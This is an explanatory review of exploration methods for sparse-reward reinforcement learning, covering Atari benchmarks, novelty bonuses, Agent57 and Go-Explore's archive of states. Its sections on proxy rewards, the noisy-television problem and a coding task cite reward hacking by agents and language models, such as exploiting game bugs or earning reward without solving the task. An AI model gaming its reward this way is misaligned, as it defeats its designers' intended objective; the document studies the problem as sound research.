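# Exploration methods for sparse-reward reinforcement learning and the unintended shortcuts they find

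## Sparse rewards, deceptive rewards and the limits of random exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot workshop, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. This works well when rewards come often. But many useful tasks give a reward only after hundreds or thousands of correct actions, so an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive anything to learn from.

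Some of the strongest results on tasks with sparse or deceptive rewards come from methods that search first and train afterwards. These methods store the states they reach, return to them and explore from there. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), from Uber AI Labs, introduced one family of them. Because the search keeps whatever scores highest, it sometimes keeps behavior that exploits a bug in the game.

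### States, actions, policies and returns

At each step the environment is in some state. In a video game, the state is everything on the screen plus any data in the console's memory that isn't shown. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action based on what it observes. An episode is one run from the starting state to a natural end, such as losing the last life, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode.

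The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it,

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies slightly below 1. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used 0.99 for their Atari agents. At that setting a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its face value, so distant rewards pull weakly on behaviour even after the agent has found them.

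An agent also has to divide its time between exploitation, taking the action that looks best, and exploration, trying something else in case it yields more reward. The most common compromise is a crude one in which the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, usually small, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Machado and colleagues ran DQN (the deep Q-network, which estimates the future return of each action) with $\varepsilon$ starting at 1 and falling to 0.01 over the first million frames. Until the first reward arrives, the estimates contain no information about where rewards are, so the agent can find one only by chance.

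### Two ways for a reward to fail

A sparse reward is given so rarely that random behaviour almost never earns it. A deceptive reward gives an immediate signal that leads the agent away from the best solution. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate both with a robot that has to find survivors in a disaster area. Survivors are few and far apart, so a reward for finding one is sparse. The designer might then add a sensible-looking penalty for damage to the robot. Early in training, moving through the rubble is much more likely to damage the robot than to find a survivor, so the penalty trains it to stay where it is.

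With a purely sparse reward, the agent learns nothing until it finds a reward, so more attempts will help if there are enough of them. If the reward is deceptive, the agent efficiently learns the wrong behavior, and more training of the same sort may only reinforce it.

### A corridor of 100 steps

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) contains a toy problem, the Blind Cliffwalk, that shows how badly random exploration scales. The agent starts at one end of a corridor of $n$ states. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward is at the far end, and an agent choosing at random reaches it with probability $2^{-n}$.

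In a 10-step corridor, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024, and a computer can make that many attempts almost instantly. For 100 steps the probability is $2^{-100}$, or about 8 in $10^{31}$. At a billion attempts per second, the average wait would be around 40 trillion years. Faster hardware barely helps, because doubling the speed lets the agent handle a corridor only one step longer in the same time.

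The corridor is hopeless for random exploration only because the agent must get every step right by luck in one unbroken run. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started their agent one step from the end, where a single correct action earns the reward, and moved the starting point back each time the agent had mastered the remainder. Training time then grew with the square of the corridor's length instead of exponentially. Their method needs someone to supply a solution in advance, but an agent that could save its furthest position and resume from there would not need one. It would take two tries per step on average, or about 200 for the whole corridor.

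Most real tasks are more forgiving than this, because they allow some wrong moves and can be solved by more than one sequence of actions. Two Atari games became the standard tests of how much this helps exploration.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

In Montezuma's Revenge the player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding enemies and traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes 24 rooms arranged as a pyramid. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, take a second ladder down to the floor, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. The key opens a door near the starting point (*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, 2016), so the player then has to retrace much of the route. A level ends in a treasure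 room, where gems worth 1,000 points each appear for a while before the game moves on. Levels are nearly identical from the third onward.

Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the first key as a product of five probabilities, one for each stage of the route. If random play passed each stage one time in ten, it would complete all five one time in 100,000. They put the actual rate at about one reward per half a million steps of random play. Rewards are therefore far more frequent than in the 100-step corridor, but still too rare for DQN, whose mostly random phase lasts a million frames and so would yield at most two rewards on average. In the tests by Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 0.2 points after 10 million frames and 0.0 after 200 million. An older kind of learner that used hand-designed image features reached about 570 points, but its score barely changed between 100 million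 and 200 million frames.

Getting the key is only the start of the game, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that rewards are hundreds of precise actions apart. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching new or surprising states. Algorithms without one had scored 2,500 or less on the game, some after as many as 22 billion frames.

Pitfall is even harder to explore, with only 32 positive rewards spread across 255 connected rooms and hazards that take points off. The best possible score is 112,000. Many rooms look alike, so the screen alone often does not show where the player is. Underground passages are useful because they skip three rooms at a time, but they also make it harder to keep track of the player's location.

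In Pitfall, an agent that stands still scores zero, while one that moves at random will almost certainly run into several penalties before it reaches a treasure, so its score is negative. Any algorithm that shifts towards behaviour with higher returns will therefore shift towards standing still, and an agent that stands still gathers no evidence that treasure exists. Results from Machado and colleagues show this happening. Their feature-based learner averaged −0.3 after 10 million frames, −0.1 after 50 million and exactly 0.0 after 100 million, with no variation between trials. DQN was still at −21.4 after 200 million. Ecoffet and colleagues describe trained agents that stand motionless or move back and forth near the start.

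### Sticky actions, no-ops and frame counts

A score on these games means little without the test conditions. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so the same button presses from the same start always produced the same result. A program can exploit this by memorising one good sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues built such a program, called the Brute, to show how well memorising can score. On Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, compared with DQN's 3,501.

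Their remedy was sticky actions, where at every frame the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for the repeated action a moment later, but a memorised sequence no longer matches the state of the game. With sticky actions, the Brute's Asterix score dropped to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123.

An older method, random no-ops, forces the agent to do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of the episode. This shifts the timing of enemies and hazards enough to make a single fixed recording of actions fail. After the delay, however, the game is as predictable as before, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. In some games, including Freeway, the delay changes nothing. A result with no-ops alone is therefore weaker evidence of a reliable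 policy than a result with sticky actions.

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, but most agents choose an action only every fourth frame and repeat it in between. Game frames include the skipped frames and training frames exclude them, so the two counts for the same experiment differ by a factor of four. Ecoffet and colleagues report game frames, as Machado and colleagues recommend. The customary training run of 200 million game frames amounts to about 38 days of continuous play.

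### Proxy rewards and shortcuts

The game score is a convenient reward because a computer can read it, but researchers usually want something else, such as an agent that gets through the levels. The proxy reward is the reward actually computed in training, and the intended objective is what the designer wants. A shortcut is behaviour that earns high proxy reward while defeating the intended objective. Pursuing a shortcut is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines as exploiting the literal reward specification in a way that departs from the designer's intent. A mild form occurs in some Atari games where, as Machado and colleagues point out, an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards forever and ignoring what a human player would take to be the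 goal.

By this definition, the motionless Pitfall agent is stuck and has not found a shortcut, because it fails the objective and also earns a poor proxy reward. A surprising solution is not always a shortcut either. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained on Montezuma's Revenge used a key that reappears after enough time, which the two researchers had not known, and continued through the game by a different route from the demonstration. Telling a clever solution from a shortcut requires a judgement about the task's purpose, which the reward function does not specify.

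### The designer's dilemma

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) gives the example of a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. Rewarding only arrival is simple and hard to misinterpret, but the robot may have to take a great many correct actions before it gets any reward. Rewarding closeness to the machine gives feedback at every step, but it can lead the robot into a dead end on the wrong side of a wall or encourage it to knock over furniture on the way.

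The first option can fail completely. In the same paper, a simulated robot arm earned a reward only for placing an object on the correct shelf, and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. The same problem arises with language models, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward often comes only if the finished answer passes a check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this the "sparse-reward wall". It reports that a 14-billion-parameter model being trained to repair software bugs was still passing a test in only about 5% of its attempts when the run stopped, and had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

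Denser rewards can help when a model rarely succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on one competition mathematics problem that it solved about 4% of the time. With a reward for only the correct final answer, it reached 10%. With partial credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92%. This was an idealised case because the researchers knew the solution and could write accurate partial credit for it. Even so, in one run, a version of the model that they had first trained to avoid the answer reached an average reward of about 0.6 without ever solving the problem.

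Some rewards that look dense are also sparse in practice. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested methods that score each step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. On a path-finding puzzle that their model never solved, that chance was zero before and after every step, so every score was zero. The model began to learn after they mixed in easier puzzles of a suitable kind.

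Can a designer add guidance without changing what the best behaviour is? In one restricted sense, yes. The gridworld paper relies on a result from 1999 about extra rewards of the form

$$F = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, for instance the negative of the distance to the goal, and the agent is moving from $s$ to $s'$. Added up over an episode with the discounting applied, the intermediate terms cancel. If $\phi$ is zero at the end, the total is $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$. No policy can gain on another by collecting the extra reward, so the best policy stays the same.

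The guarantee covers only the best policy, which training may not reach. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives a language model a bonus for varied answers in a form that preserves the best policy. It still warns that the model may optimize for the bonus and neglect correctness, because on a hard problem varied answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. It therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers. The 1999 result also leaves any flaw in the original reward in place.

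The coffee-machine story doesn't settle how much easier dense rewards are to game in practice. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because every added reward term is one more thing to exploit. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared full credit for passing all tests with partial credit per test in a coding task and found a negligible difference in reward hacking.

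A sparse reward prevents only the shortcuts that exploit partial credit. Ecoffet and colleagues list driving through a wall to reach the machine among the unwanted behaviours for the coffee robot. If the reward depended only on arrival, a robot that did this would still receive it in full. Random exploration would seldom get far enough to discover this shortcut, which gives the designer some protection, but only while exploration remains poor.

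## Rewarding novelty, and why agents lose the frontier

An agent that explores by acting at random rarely gets far from where it starts. Before Go-Explore, the usual remedy was to pay the agent for reaching somewhere new. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the reward for such an agent as

$$r = r^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$$

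where $r^{\text{ext}}$ comes from the environment, $r^{\text{int}}$ is the exploration bonus and $\beta$ sets the bonus's weight. The agent trains on the sum, but researchers judge it on $r^{\text{ext}}$ alone. The main methods differ in how they decide that a state is new.

### Counting visits

The simplest method keeps a tally $n(s)$ of visits to each state and pays

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

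The bonus measures how little experience the agent has of a state. It equals one divided by the square root of the number of visits, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The uncertainty of an average shrinks at the same rate as samples are added. As the agent gets to know the environment, the bonus fades and the real reward has more influence on what it does. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the bonus as closely related to optimism, an approach in which the designer sets the agent's initial value estimates too high, so that every untried action looks attractive until the agent tries it.

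A tally works in a small maze. In a complex game the agent may never see exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Pseudo-counts get round this with a density model, a program that learns from past images how probable each new one is. Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives to an image, and $\rho'$ the probability after it has trained on that image once more. If the model behaved like a real tally, with $\hat N$ visits to this image out of $\hat n$ in total, then

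$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving the two equations for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. What matters is how far one more look moves the model. Suppose it gives an image a probability of 1%. If one more round of training raises that to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1 and the agent earns the full bonus. If the probability rises only to 1.02%, the pseudo-count is about 50 and the bonus 0.14. Similar images raise each other's probability, so a screen that closely resembles familiar ones earns little even if the agent has never seen that exact screen. In 2016 an agent with pseudo-counts reached 6,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN had scored practically nothing.

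### Prediction error

Another way to detect novelty is to train a model to predict what happens next and reward the agent wherever the prediction is wrong. An early version, in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), learned faster than three other exploration strategies on 7 of 14 Atari games.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, from 2017, makes its predictions about a compressed description of the screen, $\phi(s)$, instead of about raw pixels. An inverse model looks at the descriptions of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the first description and the action, and predicts the second description. The bonus is the forward model's error:

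$$r^{\text{int}} = \big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The reward measures how badly the agent predicts the consequences of its own actions. The inverse model learns to guess which action the agent took, and this training shapes the description $\phi$. Only things that the agent's actions affect help with that guess, so training tends to drop everything else from $\phi$.

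Random network distillation needs no forecast at all. It uses two neural networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, trains to reproduce the first network's output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the remaining error:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \big\lVert \hat f(s;\theta) - f(s) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the second network. The output of the random network means nothing in itself. But the second network learns to match it only on states like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which introduced the method in 2018, gives a practical motive as well: bonuses based on counts and pseudo-counts are hard to use when many copies of a game run in parallel.

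### A memory for each episode

All of these bonuses fade permanently. Once an agent knows a place, it earns little for passing through again, even if the place leads somewhere unexplored. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a second novelty bonus that resets every episode.

Their agent begins each episode with an empty memory. At every step a network $f$ (a different one from the random network above) turns the screen into a list of numbers, and the agent compares it with the most similar entries $f_i$ already in memory. The episodic bonus is

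$$r^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(f(x_t), f_i)} + c}, \qquad K(x,y) = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2(x,y)/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen, $d$ is the distance between two entries, $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to a near neighbour, and $c$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001. The similarity $K$ is 1 for an identical state and about 0.001 for one at the average distance, so the sum roughly counts visits to the current state during this episode. With ten neighbours, the bonus is about 0.3 if all ten match the current state exactly and about 10 if all ten lie at the average distance.

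Random network distillation supplies the long-term part. The agent converts the distillation error into a factor $\alpha$, which is above 1 when the error is larger than average, and multiplies:

$$r^{\text{int}} = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

The agent can earn up to five times the episodic bonus for reaching a state it has never visited in any episode. It still earns the basic bonus on its first visit to a state in each new episode, even if it has visited that state in thousands of earlier ones.

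Because this bonus never disappears, it would always influence the agent's behaviour. The researchers therefore trained 32 policies in one shared network, with $\beta$ ranging from 0 to 0.3. They report the scores of the policy with $\beta = 0$, which ignores the bonus.

### The noisy television and other ways to game a bonus

Suppose one room of a maze contains a television showing random static. No model can predict the next frame, so an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can stand in front of the screen and keep collecting the bonus indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. The bonus is a proxy for learning about the environment. Watching static is a shortcut in the sense defined earlier because it earns a high bonus without any useful exploration.

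Random network distillation solves part of the problem. Its target depends only on the current image, so the predictor does not have to predict the next one. But static keeps producing images the predictor has never trained on, so its prediction error can stay high.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built the Random Disco Maze to test this. Each episode takes place in a new maze of 21 by 21 squares, and stepping into a wall ends it. At every step, each piece of wall takes a random colour from a set of five. There is no outside reward. An agent driven by random network distillation learned to avoid the walls, since ending the episode would cut off its bonus, but it did not learn to explore, because moving back and forth between two squares produced a new pattern of colours every time.

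The remedy was to train the network $f$ as an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Wall colours don't help predict which way the agent moved, so training doesn't push the network to encode them. With the trained network, the Never Give Up agent followed each branch of the maze to its end, then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to reach an unvisited area. With $f$ untrained, the same agent failed just as random network distillation had.

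The filter compares two consecutive observations, so it can miss an action whose effects appear later. It also might not help with a television that has a remote control, because the agent's own actions then change the picture.

Pitfall's on-screen timer creates a small version of the noisy television problem, because it changes the image even when the agent stays in the same room. One version of Never Give Up averaged 15,200 points on Pitfall without the long-term factor and 9,400 with it, and the Never Give Up paper suggests the timer as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that agents trained with random network distillation often keep interacting with dangerous objects instead of moving on. The difference itself is uncertain, because each version was run only three times and the scores varied widely between runs.

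A bonus can conflict with the task even when there is no noise. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) describes an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, so with a large enough bonus, the best plan is to avoid the coin and visit every other square. The same conflict arises in the Atari game Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point but restarts the round, while wandering about keeps producing new positions. Never Give Up scored no better than random play on Surround. On Pong, a single-policy version of it averaged −9.4 points, while the same base agent without any bonus scored 20.9, close to the maximum of 21. Using 32 policies, one of which ignored the bonus, brought the score back to 19.6.

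Unlike the guidance rewards in the previous section, novelty bonuses do not cancel out over an episode, so they can change which behaviour is best.

### Detachment

A bonus that fades does less lasting damage to the agent's behaviour, but it can cause the agent to lose track of a promising region before fully exploring it. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment and illustrate it with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes, one to the west and one to the east.

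1. By chance the agent enters the west maze first. The bonus draws it onward until it has explored about half.
2. A few random actions then take it into the east maze, where everything is new. The bonus there is plentiful, so the policy shifts east.
3. The agent explores the whole east maze and uses up the bonus in it.
4. No bonus remains near the starting point. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path to it.

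If the agent has crossed each square of that path 10,000 times, a count-based bonus is 0.01 per square. Meanwhile, the agent's neural network has trained for a long time on the east maze and has probably overwritten what it had learned about the western route (catastrophic forgetting). So the agent has to learn the route again, without the bonus that guided it before.

Restoring the bonus after a while may not help, because the agent could repeat the same cycle. In theory, a replay buffer, which stores past experience for the agent to keep training on, could prevent detachment. But buffers have limited room and typically discard the oldest data first, so the buffer would have to be large enough to hold the western data until the agent needed it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that large buffers make training less stable.

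### Derailment

An agent may fail to return to a distant state even when the novelty bonus still rewards going there. To explore beyond that state, it first has to repeat the route to it, but most algorithms add random actions throughout the episode, even when the agent should just follow the route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this failure derailment.

Suppose the route takes 500 exact actions and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, the level to which Ali Taïga and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ in most of their agents. The chance of completing the route undisturbed is

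$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7%, which is one attempt in 150. This is close to a worst case. A random action is sometimes the right one by luck, and many games allow the player to recover from a mistake. But hard-exploration games contain many jumps where a mistake costs a life.

Less noise makes the route easier to complete, but it also means the agent explores less once it reaches the end. If 0.1% of actions are random, the agent completes the route without a random action 61% of the time. It then has less than a 10% chance of taking any random actions in the next 100 steps.

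Annealing, which starts with a lot of noise and reduces it during training, has the same problem. Early on, the agent explores a great deal but cannot reach the distant state. By the time the noise is low enough for the agent to reach that state reliably, too little noise remains to explore beyond it.

Many algorithms choose actions by sampling from the policy's own probabilities. This could in principle solve the problem, because the policy would be confident on the familiar route and uncertain past the end of it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that neural networks don't behave this way, because they are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, counteracts the overconfidence. But the bonus applies equally everywhere, so one large enough to make the agent explore new territory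 also makes it stray from the known route. Go-Explore avoids this compromise by storing the states it has reached in an archive and adding random actions only after it has returned to one of them.

### Testing bonuses across 60 games

Researchers often tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and compared results from different learning algorithms, training lengths and rules on sticky actions, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore attached several bonuses to the same learner, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions on each of 60 Atari games.

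On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation averaged close to 5,000 points, far above $\varepsilon$-greedy, which acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module beat $\varepsilon$-greedy only narrowly. Random network distillation did no better than pseudo-counts, though it is the newer method.

But the bonuses showed no visible benefit overall on the other six games that researchers class as hard to explore with sparse rewards, and $\varepsilon$-greedy did better on Gravitar. Every method still had a negative average score on Pitfall after 50 million frames.

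Across the full set of games, gains on a few came with losses of about the same size on others. One pseudo-count agent scored 19,228 on Seaquest after 50 million frames, compared with 4,916 for $\varepsilon$-greedy. But it scored 4.6 on Robotank and 0 on Elevator Action, where $\varepsilon$-greedy scored 62.2 and 55,982. Retuning two of the bonuses on five easier games did not change the overall pattern. Neither did training for a billion frames, and only random network distillation made further progress on Montezuma's Revenge with the longer training.

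One possible explanation is that Rainbow already trains more often on rare but informative experiences, so it may not need an extra reward to seek out more of them. The study also left out some of the training techniques originally used with the bonuses, and it tuned them for 200 million frames, whereas the best-known result for random network distillation had used 1.97 billion. The results are strong evidence against expecting a general improvement from adding a fading bonus to any agent, but they don't rule out that a different design could do better with much more training.

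### Agent57

Agent57 tests that possibility. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues made three main changes to Never Give Up. They gave the game reward and the bonus separate networks, so that a large bonus would not overwhelm the estimates of the game reward. They added a controller that picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode, favouring those that have recently scored well. They also trained on longer stretches of play, with discount factors as high as 0.9999 for games where actions have delayed consequences.

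Agent57 was the first learning agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The researchers also ran the controller on R2D2, the agent underneath Never Give Up, without any bonus. Average scores on six hard-exploration games show where novelty mattered:

| Game | Human benchmark | R2D2 with controller, no bonus | Never Give Up | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
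| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 3,000 | 10,400 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 8,400 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,700 | 100,000 | 79,716 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 21,068 | 14,100 | 19,214 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 67,306 | 4,900 | 44,200 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 2,259 | 1,700 | 2,624 |

On the first three games, only the agents with a bonus beat the human benchmark. On Gravitar and Solaris, the agent without a bonus did best. Ali Taïga and colleagues also found that bonuses help on a few games and can hurt on others, although here the benefit extends beyond Montezuma's Revenge.

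Agent57's test conditions were lenient. It played without sticky actions, and the environment's only randomness was a delay of up to 30 no-ops at the start. The reported score is the highest point that the average over six runs reached during training, which favours lucky peaks. Ecoffet and colleagues leave these scores out of their comparisons because they consider the conditions easier and mostly deterministic.

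Training also took very long. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion, or 390 times the customary 200 million, to pass it on the last game, Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a later agent, MEME, needed far fewer frames. On Asterix, MEME scored 861,781 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 2,777 after a billion and 763,477 after 90 billion.

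### Evidence for detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that agents with exploration bonuses stall because of detachment and derailment. Go-Explore's high scores are consistent with this hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because the method differs from those agents in several ways at once. Their most direct evidence is for derailment. In 18 of 20 runs, a simulated robot arm with a count-based bonus touched an object more than about ten times as often as it grasped it, even though grasping often earned some of the highest bonuses.

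The billion-frame runs by Ali Taïga and colleagues offer some support for detachment. Scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and the researchers suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress. They also say that tuning the bonuses for longer training would probably have improved the results, so the scores may have stalled because of poor tuning rather than detachment.

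Never Give Up provides a more informative comparison, though it was not designed to test the hypothesis. Its episodic bonus rewards the agent again in every episode for following the path to an old frontier, which should reduce detachment. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained several versions of the same base agent for 35 billion frames each. On Pitfall, the version with only random network distillation, whose bonus fades, averaged −0.5 points, and the version with only the episodic bonus averaged 15,200, as the hypothesis would predict. But on Montezuma's Revenge the fading bonus averaged 10,400 points and the episodic one 3,000, so fading bonuses cannot be the whole explanation.

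The Pitfall runs also show that an agent can travel far without an archive. The full Never Give Up agent explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 of them before it reached its first treasure. These runs did not use sticky actions, which would have disturbed the agent's route much as its own random actions do. Agent57 reduces the disturbance from random actions by running 256 copies of the game, with the share of random actions ranging from 40% down to about 0.03%. The copy with the lowest share would complete a 500-step route undisturbed about 88% of the time, but it would also take very few random actions after arriving, so any exploration there would have to come from a policy that had learned to seek out new states.

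On Montezuma's Revenge, part of the difficulty was using what the agent had already found. To score above 16,000 points, the agent must reach the second level, which takes many actions that pay off only much later. Never Give Up's most exploratory policy scored higher than the policy meant to maximise the score, which had not learned to use what the exploratory policy found.

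## Building an archive of visited states

Go-Explore starts with an archive that contains only the opening state of the game. Its exploration phase then repeats five steps:

1. Select an entry from the archive, favouring those that seem likely to lead somewhere new.
2. Return to that state without taking any random actions on the way. In the main Atari experiments, the program does this by reloading a saved copy of the game.
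3. Explore from there with random actions. On Atari this lasts for 100 actions, or until the episode ends.
4. Assign every state met on the way to a cell, which is a group of similar states that the archive treats as one entry.
5. Update the archive. Add any new cells, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route is better.

During random exploration, the agent repeats its previous action with 95% probability and otherwise picks one at random. It makes a fresh choice about once every 20 actions, or 1.3 seconds of play, so the character tends to run or climb in one direction for a while instead of jittering in place. For a simulated robot arm, Ecoffet and colleagues used bursts of 30 actions and a 90% chance of repeating.

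This phase needs no neural network. The program learns no policy and estimates no returns, so catastrophic forgetting cannot occur. In 2019, each run used a single machine with 22 processor cores. Random play from the start of Montezuma's Revenge rarely reaches the first key, but with an archive it reached an average of 35 rooms in 1.2 billion game frames, more than the 24 rooms of the first level. Each burst of actions only has to get slightly further than an earlier one, as if an agent in the 100-step corridor could save its position.

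The output is a collection of recorded action sequences. A separate training phase has to turn them into a policy.

### Grouping states into cells

A game has too many states for the archive to store each one, so it groups similar states into cells. If the cells are too fine, nearly every frame creates a new entry, and the agent spends its time exploring from states that hardly differ. If they are too coarse, the agent can make progress without leaving a known cell.

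The 2019 version of Go-Explore used a simple method to group Atari frames into cells. It converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 11 by 8 pixels by averaging, and reduced the brightness of each pixel to 8 levels. Two frames belonged to the same cell if all 88 resulting numbers matched. The method used no information about the rules of the game, but Ecoffet and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations. The settings that suited Montezuma's Revenge later proved too coarse for Pitfall.

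The 2021 version chooses the width, height and number of intensities automatically. It keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames, tries out different settings on them and scores the resulting cells with

$$O(\mathbf{p}, n) = \frac{H_n(\mathbf{p})}{L(n,T)}$$

where $n$ is the number of cells that the sample would fill, $\mathbf{p}$ lists the share of frames in each cell, and $T$ is a target number of cells. The numerator measures how evenly the frames are spread:

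$$H_n(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}$$

This is the entropy of the shares divided by the highest value possible with $n$ cells, so it equals 1 when every cell holds the same number of frames. With two cells, an even split gives 1, and a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08. The denominator penalises a number of cells that is far from the target:

$$L(n,T) = \sqrt{\left|\frac{n}{T} - 1\right| + 1}$$

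This term equals 1 when $n = T$ and 2 when there are four times too many cells, which halves the objective. With too few cells it never exceeds about 1.41, so it can penalize an excess of cells more heavily than a shortage. The best settings can change as the agent reaches new parts of a game, so the program repeats the search at regular intervals and then converts the archive to the new cells.

A designer can also use domain knowledge about what matters in a task to define cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, a cell consists of the character's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level and the rooms where the player found any keys still held. For Pitfall, it consists of position and room. The program reads all of this from the screen. It finds the character by looking for a shade that appears nowhere else, and it infers a change of room when the character jumps from one edge of the screen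 to the other.

With these cells, the 2019 exploration phase found an average of 238 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 35 in twice as many frames when it used shrunken images. Some of the improvement may be due to the rule for choosing where to explore, which was also better in the runs with domain knowledge.

The same approach works outside Atari, as long as someone can say which features matter. For the robot arm, a cell records which half-metre cube the gripper is in, whether it is touching or grasping the object, whether the object is on the target shelf, and how far any door or latch has moved. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) builds cells for games that describe each scene in words. It converts each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds the lists together and attaches the player's score so far. A room with an unchanged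 description therefore counts as a new cell if the player has earned points since the last visit.

### Choosing a cell to explore from

For most of its 2021 Atari experiments, Go-Explore gives each cell the weight

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}}$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of bursts of exploration in which the agent has visited the cell. Several visits in one burst count once. A cell seen 3 times has a weight of 0.5, and a cell seen 99 times has a weight of 0.1. The chance of selecting a cell is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive, so the program is five times as likely to pick the cell seen 3 times.

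The formula closely resembles the count-based exploration bonus, but it determines where the agent starts rather than its reward. This guards against detachment. In the example with two mazes, an agent with an archive would need no bonus along the western path, because it could return directly to the frontier however familiar the route had become. A cell's weight also never reaches zero, so every cell can still be chosen.

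The preference for new cells is fairly mild. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 cells seen 99 times each and 20 frontier cells seen 3 times each. The old cells have a total weight of 100 and the frontier cells 10, so only one selection in 11 goes to the frontier, compared with one in 51 under uniform selection.

The 2019 version scored cells with a longer formula that combined how often the program had seen a cell, how often it had chosen that cell, and how often it had done so since last finding something new or better from there. With the settings for Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, a cell seen once and never chosen scored about 4.5. After one selection its score fell to about 1.4, and an old cell scored close to 1. The program therefore favored cells it had not yet tried and chose almost uniformly among the rest. Ecoffet and colleagues say that rules of this kind beat uniform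 selection in preliminary tests, but they do not show the data.

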